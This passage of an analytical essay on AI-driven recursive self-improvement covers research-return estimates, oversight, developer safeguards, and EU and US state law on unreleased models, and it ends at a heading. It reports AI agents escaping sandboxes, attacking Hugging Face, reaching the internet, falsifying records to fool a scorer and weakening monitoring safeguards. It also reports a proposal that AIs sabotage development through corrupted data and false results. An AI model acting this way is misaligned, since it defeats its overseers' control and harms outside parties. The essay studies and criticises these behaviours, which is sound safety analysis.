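Most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from a jump at the start. They imagine AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would immediately become about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They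 call all this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Estimates of *r*

The estimates of *r* come from the past work of human researchers. Davidson and Houlden start with data on computer vision from the research group Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust this figure several times:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models;
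- up to 4, for improvements made after pretraining;
- down to 3, because the hardware for experiments would no longer grow;
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get new, larger scales of hardware on which to find easy gains;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably get worse over time.

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The upward adjustments rely on small experiments, studies of human productivity and a good deal of judgement. Without those upward adjustments, the two hardware adjustments would reduce 1.4 to about 0.6, and progress would slow. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much a more capable model is worth compared with extra copies of the old one.

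Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating capable researchers and numerous researchers as interchangeable. Taken literally, that assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for an intelligence explosion. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, research is held up by the humans who do the rest, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient means the same chips have to cover more work.

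Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. This gives an *r* for efficiency of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The equivalent figure for learning new tasks is 3.45, but its range also extends below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations use noisy historical data.

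Tadepalli compares several other estimates from Epoch AI's researchers, who get 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1. An earlier Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson gives a range of 1 to 4. These figures make acceleration plausible, but the data are too weak to show that it is likely.

### The dispute over hardware

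Researchers test most ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A company that had a million AI systems doing research but no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test.

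The disagreement is about how far careful thought can replace experiments. Researchers with plenty of time to think could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and catch bugs before wasting a run. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the chips would slow them by only 40%. But those researchers were considering a tenfold change, and Davidson and Houlden's scenario increases the amount of thinking 900-fold.

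*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. In the paper's basic model it could, but in a second model, which accounted for the size of the leading AI systems, progress required both. The second result makes sense if some ideas have to be tested at close to full size, because experiments then become more expensive as AI systems grow. Since the same data support opposite answers, they do not settle the dispute.

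Some improvements also work only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that didn't depend on scale contributed only about 2.6-fold. If researchers with fixed hardware could make only scale-independent gains, Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would drop to about 0.1. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for methods suited to larger scales because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for and find different methods.

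Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes two deductions for hardware, so combining it with *a* = 0.5 would count the hardware constraint twice. The middle row of the table shows how a shortage of chips could stop acceleration, but it is not a corrected version of their forecast.

Ege Erdil, who used to help run Epoch AI, is among the best-known sceptics. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software-only explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. This is still fairly sceptical, but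 a 20% chance within about two years is a strong reason to prepare.

### Whether acceleration can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress can keep accelerating without extra staff or chips only if each one-point gain in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 on this index.

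The actual gain in output per point since early 2025 appears to be about 9%. Models gained 16 points over that period, while Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in output, and 9% compounded 16 times is about fourfold. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true average may be lower than 9%. However, the recent figure could be higher than the average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising.

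The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that the return to research, roughly equivalent to *r*, is exactly 1. If the return were 1.2, the threshold would be about 13%. At 1.89, Epoch AI's figure for language models, it would be about 8%, and progress might already be past it. This comparison is rough because the studies define research effort somewhat differently, but it shows that the 9% figure can rule out very little.

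Acceleration could also begin and then stop. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at, then has to wait for the other parts to improve. They think the fastest gains will come in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. These gains might do little for the wider economy but could still be dangerous, because much of AI's hacking ability comes from programming.

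### How people could lose the ability to check

Even slowing progress could be too fast for human reviewers. Suppose that a thorough review of each doubling in software quality takes three weeks. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so reviewers would have plenty of time. After their eightfold jump, a doubling would take about 11 days. If *r* were only 0.7, the next two would take about 15 and 21 days in the simple model, so reviewers would still fall behind at first. The initial jump may therefore matter more for oversight than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

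Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, made a similar point about society as a whole. Governments and universities respond slowly, so they might fail to keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach human level. Krakovna bases this argument on how institutions generally behave and does not measure how quickly they could respond in an emergency.

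A company can wait for its staff to check a change before adopting it. Davidson and Houlden's forecast explicitly assumes no pauses for people to understand developments, make them safe or assess legal risks. It describes how fast progress could be without such oversight, so it cannot show that oversight would fail. A company that spent three weeks reviewing every doubling could still fit in 17 doublings a year, compared with about four at the recent rate. However, a rival could skip the reviews and move faster, and three weeks might stop being enough as the systems became harder to understand.

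A model that helps train its successor could pass on its own faults. Some of the steps this would require have already happened. A preference for owls passed from one model to another through training data that contained only numbers, and two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. But neither case shows a harmful goal surviving through several generations of models.

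More generations would give such a goal more chances to appear. If each new model had an independent 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that tests missed, the chance of at least one after ten generations would be about 40%. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping old versions for comparison and by using training data that the previous model did not write, though both would take time.

As the work grows, people will rely on AI to explain and check it. Anthropic already has Claude review its code, and METR relied on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read most of the evidence. An AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the AI that did the work, and if both have learned the same bad habits, it may also have a reason to hide problems.

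The best reply to the worry about speed is that AI could also make oversight faster. If AI speeds up reviewing as much as it speeds up research, human reviewers will not fall behind just because there is more to review. Claude agents have done well in an experiment on supervising stronger models. A company could use an older model that it understands well, or one from another developer, as the reviewer to reduce the risk that it shares faults with the model it checks.

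How well AI-assisted review works will depend on what the reviewer has to check. It is easy to confirm that a new program runs faster, but much harder to confirm that a new model has no hidden tendency to cheat. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up the easily checked improvements most. AI assistance could therefore help people keep up with most of the work while they fall behind on the part that matters most for safety.

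### Whether an AI would want a better successor

Most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that a capable AI would try to improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it would often have good reason not to. People fear a more capable AI because its goals might conflict with theirs, and an AI would have the same reason to fear its successor. Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, so the argument does not require AI to have feelings.

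An AI trained to make paper clips could build a more capable successor and give it exactly the same training objective, but this would not guarantee that the successor had the same goals. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, because bending earned rewards in training. Its successor might discover that casting them is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The two would then compete for metal to use in different ways, and the successor would probably get it because it is more capable.

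Real systems do learn the wrong goals in this way. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

An AI could copy itself exactly without new training, but if its goal were to bend metal itself, rather than to have metal bent, the copy would compete with it. Running on faster hardware would be safer for the AI, but it might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

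Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: self-improvement, recognising the danger of self-improvement, and making a successor share its goals (alignment). Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks that recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can do it, and that alignment is hardest, since nobody has solved it. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if the decision were left to AI systems, which would give people time to solve alignment first.

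He also answers the objection that an AI might solve alignment before self-improvement, and could then improve itself without fear. He replies that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than AI research, in which case people should be able to solve it too. That is reassuring only if alignment is about equally hard for people and AIs. An AI that understood its own goals better than people understand theirs might find it easier to pass them on.

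The argument has several other weak points, some of which Salib raises himself:

- **People may not give the AI a choice.** Companies can keep building better models whatever the current ones would prefer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of another model because researchers told it to.
- **The AI may have no goals to protect.** A system that works like a tool could improve other systems without recognising any threat to itself. Salib calls this a serious danger but excludes it from his definition of self-improvement.
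- **Some improvements may leave its goals alone.** The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the program around a model whose weights never changed. An AI would have less reason to fear this than a newly trained successor.
- **The AI may misjudge the risk.** It could wrongly believe that it had solved alignment, or accept a small danger to finish an urgent task.

Events since 2024 support part of Salib's account. GPT-4 could explain the danger before models were much good at AI research, as his preferred order implies. But models now do a large share of the work on their successors, and progress has not levelled off. People still direct that work, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that a model's own reluctance does little to slow progress while people are in charge.

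Salib suggests that reluctant AI systems might stop people from building more powerful ones by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. He presents this as a possible way to save humanity from superintelligence, but a developer whose models secretly did this would already have lost control of its research.

### A loop that needs no release

Everything in the acceleration model could happen inside one company. The developer already has the AI system, the code, the chips and the tests, and an improved version can start work on its successor as soon as it is ready. Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when a company deploys research AI internally, and it does not require the company to sell that AI.

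Progress on a fixed supply of chips would also be harder to see from outside, because a software-only loop could run on hardware the company already owned. If progress depended on building new data centres, or on earning the money to pay for them, outsiders could watch construction sites and sales figures. OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself for about six months. At 11 days per doubling, a similar delay would allow about 16 doublings while the public still used a model from before the first.

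## Safeguards that developers apply during training and testing

If a self-improvement loop runs inside one company, or an agent hacks its way out of a company's test, that company's staff are the first people who could slow it down. Developers have seven main measures they can use before release. The first comes before a training run, and the last is deleting the model.

### Before and during a training run

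Before training a model, a developer can try to forecast what it will be able to do. Otherwise, the model may turn out to have an ability nobody has prepared for, and new security controls can take weeks or months to build. Forecasters usually extrapolate from earlier models or train smaller ones first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August and used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

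Forecasts work only if abilities grow fairly regularly. In June 2025, OpenAI saw its models approaching a threshold for biological knowledge and planned extra safeguards in advance. It was less successful with the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was monitoring that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had used its forecast to decide how much protection the model got, so the bad estimate also removed monitoring as a safeguard.

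Testing a model at intervals during training can catch capabilities that forecasts miss. Without these tests, a model might cross a threshold halfway through a run while staff go on treating it as weaker. OpenAI got its warning about Astra from tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had decided only the night before that it could not rule out its top hacking rating for Astra.

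Interval testing assumes that the model shows its full ability in the tests and that little changes between them. The second assumption is becoming less reliable. OpenAI noted in its 2025 safety policy update that it could sometimes improve a model without a major new training run. A testing schedule tied to such runs would miss these improvements. OpenAI now combines frequent automated tests with slower, expert-led ones.

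### Containing the model

Isolated test environments are meant to stop an agent from attacking outsiders or the developer's other systems. They work only if the agent can't break through the barriers and the developer knows every way out. After July, OpenAI built three layers of isolation for its research systems. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

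Extra layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers has a 5% chance of containing a hole that an agent can use. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if all three rely on a shared service that has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the overall risk is about 1 in 100. In July, the package service was such a shared weakness. OpenAI has since removed some shared services, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

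Securing a model's weights protects against theft and against the model copying itself elsewhere. In August, OpenAI added encryption and other protections for Astra's weights. Encryption protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a person or AI agent with control of that computer may still be able to take them.

Limiting which employees can use a model reduces the risk from a malicious employee and leaves outsiders fewer accounts to steal. It does not prevent harm that the model causes without being asked. Only a few OpenAI employees used the prototype, but the agents still attacked Hugging Face, although no employee had asked them to attack anyone. Developers therefore also need to restrict what the model itself can access.

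### Stopping and deleting a model

Stopping a model after something has gone wrong limits the harm only if somebody notices and decides to act in time. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a mistake in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

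A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for its most serious alerts. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was in that category, staff took roughly five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs, *Control Room*, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. This is an improvement because staff no longer depend on each researcher to build a stop function into their own program. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, which may have been most of the delay in September.

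Deleting a model that nobody should use prevents anyone from stealing or restarting it, but only if the developer knows where every copy is. OpenAI overlooked one version of its prototype until 29 July. Deletion also does not affect other models that learned from the deleted model's output. OpenAI encrypted its prototype instead of deleting it, which preserves evidence for investigators but leaves a copy that somebody could steal.

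### What the companies have promised

Apart from the law, a company's own safety policy is the main thing that commits it to these measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

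| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected systems without help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No formal threshold | Gives attackers enough help to add severe harm |
| Self-replication | Research category, no threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
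| Self-improvement | Critical: fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress twice as fast as its earlier sustained rate | AI progress well above historical rates, or automation of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
| What it binds | High: release. Critical: development too | Published risk reports, which also cover internal use | Mainly security and release; for self-improvement, large-scale internal use too |

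Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are so far apart that a pace of research that counts as an emergency under one policy could be unremarkable under the other. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which almost reaches Anthropic's threshold but is far from OpenAI's. The two companies measure from different baselines, but that does not explain a gap this large.

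Developers also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing on its own would not help if less careful rivals continued. If one of its models crosses a threshold now, the company's main obligation is to explain publicly why the risk is acceptable.

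OpenAI's Critical rating is the most explicit about development, requiring safeguards while the company is still building a model, whether or not it plans to release it. Astra was the first test of this rule. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting. The company let safety research resume first. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model the same month. The rule delayed OpenAI's work by some weeks but did not prevent the company from building or selling a model at the highest level of danger the policy defines.

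The safeguard requirements also had a gap below the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High for hacking, and the prototype that attacked Hugging Face was about the same size. If the prototype deserved the same rating, the main requirement would have applied only before release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype.

### OpenAI's changes after July

The plan in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, closes part of this gap. The company now intends to test alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in unfinished models, models that only its staff will use, and models that help train others. It is also setting thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Depending on the severity, staff should contain the model at once, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next run. The behaviour behind the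 July attack had grown over weeks of training, so such rules might have led someone to intervene much earlier.

The report also includes a commitment to decide who must respond to an incident and who may pause or restart the work. With a clearer rule, the on-call staff might have stopped the test on 27 June.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the monitoring was built after that attack and should be able to catch it. The September incident is a better test because the agent used a route the company had not anticipated. The monitoring did well in that incident, but the response was slow.

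In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. Research gets the strictest isolation, partly because the model has not finished its safety training and partly because the experiments can be larger than anything a customer would run. In one case, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid mathematics. That is too many agents for a person to check each action.

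Internal deployment takes a model out of isolation and may give it access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. From this point, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, although it accepts that alignment is not yet dependable enough to prevent harm during research. Its tests before internal deployment include replays of real coding work. Staff use is subject to the same filters against misuse for hacking and biological weapons as the public product.

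In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of its long-running model, but rejected catching constant escape attempts as a medium- or long-term plan. If a model keeps trying to get around its limits and gets better at it, the safeguards have to improve at least as fast. OpenAI's plan to use stronger models for security work might achieve that for a while. Training models that do not make the attempts would be safer. OpenAI is working on this too, but it has not waited for success before training more capable models.

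OpenAI describes safety cases for training runs as a goal. Making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

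Withholding the model from release protected customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but the dangers of development remained, because theft, misuse by staff, escape from a test and corrupted research can all happen without a release. The fault OpenAI described was also in what the model tended to do, so it could appear as easily in the company's own work as in anyone else's.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it investigated how the agent had reached the chatbot and added two independent layers of barriers. A pause reduces the number of agents running and gives staff time to repair the environment, but it does not make the existing weights any safer from theft.

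Withholding a model can still help indirectly. Fewer computers hold a copy, and the company earns nothing from selling it, which weakens the incentive to build another one like it. The incentive weakens only slightly if the model is valuable for the company's own research.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, some staff were asking whether whole generations of models should stay unreleased. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, which summarises the report, some of these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain during internal tests. Staff were debating three options:

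- keep future frontier models for internal use only;
- sell narrower products and limit outside access;
- stop training more powerful models.

The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are or how serious the containment failures were. But people who have worked with the models know things that outsiders cannot find out.

Restricting a model to internal use makes little sense as a safeguard if its developer cannot contain it. Locking away the weights and not using them reduces the danger considerably. Letting engineers use the model takes it out of isolation and gives it access to code and research, which also creates the conditions for recursive self-improvement.

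The case for keeping a model internal is stronger when the danger is hacking. Criminals cannot use a model they have no access to, and software owners get more time to fix flaws. A company could share the model with a small group of defenders and keep most of this benefit. However, the developer's network is one of the worst places to put a model that attacks systems on its own initiative.

Selling narrower products has the same limitation, because the full model would still exist inside the company. Only the third option prevents new dangers from arising in development, and the company would still have to secure or delete what it had already built. Anthropic responded to the report by saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

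### Companies as their own judges

In all these decisions, the company that wants to build the model also judges whether it is safe to continue. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, just as a model was reaching the framework's highest level.

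OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run about a fifth more work on the same chips, which gives developers a reason to be lenient. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training. Anthropic may have been right, because it had not suffered the same failure, but outsiders had little way of checking.

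OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI had partly anticipated the criticism by promising to confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. These conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements quietly, but the company would still decide whether it had met the conditions.

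The best evidence in the companies' favour is that they have sometimes acted against their own interests. OpenAI paused training twice, shelved a model that was nearly ready to sell, and published embarrassing details about its own mistakes. Any OpenAI employee can now propose that it disclose an incident, although the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. Company staff also know their systems far better than a regulator would and can change a safeguard within days, whereas an annual outside inspection would not have stopped the September agent.

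OpenAI made most of its tougher decisions after its agents had broken into another company. Its staff had seen warnings before the break-in and, despite their expertise, judged them tolerable. A competitive company will always have reasons to interpret an ambiguous warning favourably. Outside assessors could help most with decisions that leave time for a second opinion, such as whether to begin a large run or move a model out of isolation.

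OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to set safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments. In a separate statement, OpenAI backed international standards for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such rules may suit a company because they would also bind its rivals, but that is also a good reason to have them. Without them, a developer that pauses has to trust its competitors not to use the time to overtake it, and the public has to rely on the developer not changing its mind.

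## Legal duties that apply before release

An outside authority can check a company's decisions about an unreleased model only if the law covers that model. Many AI rules start to apply when a product goes on sale, so they may not cover a model that the developer keeps to itself. The European Union and three American states have rules that apply before release, but these leave large gaps, especially for training and testing.

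### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act does not clearly state whether those duties cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

The simplest argument that the Act covers internal use is that it applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an internal coding agent to its Paris office has arguably done that. The Act also applies to foreign companies when somebody uses their systems' output in the EU, so a developer could run a research agent entirely in California and still come under the Act by sending the results to its engineers in Europe.

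These provisions concern AI systems, meaning a model together with its tools and interface. The Act covers a general-purpose model by itself only after its "placing on the market", and a model used only inside the company does not obviously meet that condition. Pistillo argues from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model outside such a system, so almost any model in serious internal use would qualify.

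Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" includes use in the developer's own business. European Commission guidelines support this reading by listing a model used for "internal processes" as an example. But the reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves hardly any difference between the two phrases.

The main arguments against coverage come from three exemptions.

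- **Work before deployment.** Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that come before a company puts a system into service or on the market. Pistillo takes "into service" to include internal deployment, so the exemption ends when staff start using the system. It would still cover at least part of training and early testing.
- **Scientific research.** Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer might claim that its AI researcher does science.
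- **Purely internal processes.** Recital 97 also contains a sentence against coverage. The duties for models should not apply if a company uses its own model for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of research. Under this test, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's chips more efficient would not be. Pistillo accepts that the line is blurry, because some pure science is done on a huge scale (at CERN's particle collider, for example) and basic research often ends up in products.

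He mentions the sentence about internal processes only in a footnote, but it may be a developer's best defence. The natural reply to that defence is that an agent which builds the next product is essential to providing it. This reply seems convincing for AI systems that do AI research, but less so for a model that only looks for flaws in the company's own network.

The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is clearer about models that a company intends to release. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and continue development only if they judge the most serious risks acceptable. They must consider whether the model could automate AI research. Their reports must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop it further over the next six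 months. The American rules below deal less directly with AI research by AI.

However, the signatory itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code does not settle whether the Act covers a model that nobody plans to release. There was no plan to release the OpenAI prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. A few staff used it, so whether the Act applied could depend on where they worked.

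### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main safety duties begin only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and the other legislators behind the three laws called in September for developers to agree on a slower pace.

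The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and the computing used to train Llama 3.1 falls between the two.

All three apply even to models that a company never releases, because they define catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing and using a model. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

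California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months, under the provision quoted in the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

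The duty to follow the framework lets the state enforce a company's own promises. For instance, if OpenAI's framework had included its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, and the rule had applied to the agent that got online in September, the slow response might have broken the law. The duty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The law firm O'Melveny gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

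New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but somewhat stricter. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", security for unreleased weights, and the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Large developers may not develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the law does not require anyone to judge the model safe.

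Illinois adds a requirement for annual independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first in any state. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. Such auditors would have been useful at OpenAI, where METR had to agree not to examine the company's safeguards. But the audits check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with undemanding standards could pass every year.

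The public will see little of what companies report about internal use. In New York and Illinois, the summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the yearly public reports on incidents will be anonymised. Confidentiality makes sense for details that could help a thief, but it leaves outsiders dependent on officials to notice problems, and even officials may have trouble. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

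### Why California did not require a report

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
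2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

Nobody died or was injured in the July attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because ExploitGym tests hacking.

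A lawyer could argue that the agents' deception was reportable because some of them falsified records. But the deception was mostly aimed at an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether this counts as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The state would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is reasonable, but the fact that the attack began in a test does not settle whether the deception was reportable.

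A report on the attack might not have helped much anyway, because OpenAI went public the day after it realised that its agents were probably responsible, two weeks before California's deadline would have passed. Reports about the message board and the forbidden internet access in May and June could have been far more useful as warnings, but the definition is best suited to recording disasters, and those events injured nobody either.

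State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. California's attorney general is now investigating the attack, so a company can face legal consequences even if it had no duty to report.

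OpenAI, which once lobbied against SB 53, now wants it strengthened. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to require monitoring and stronger security during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. This would be a serious objection if the new duties applied to everyone, but start-ups would not have to pay for them if they applied only above the existing $500 million threshold.

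### Federal powers

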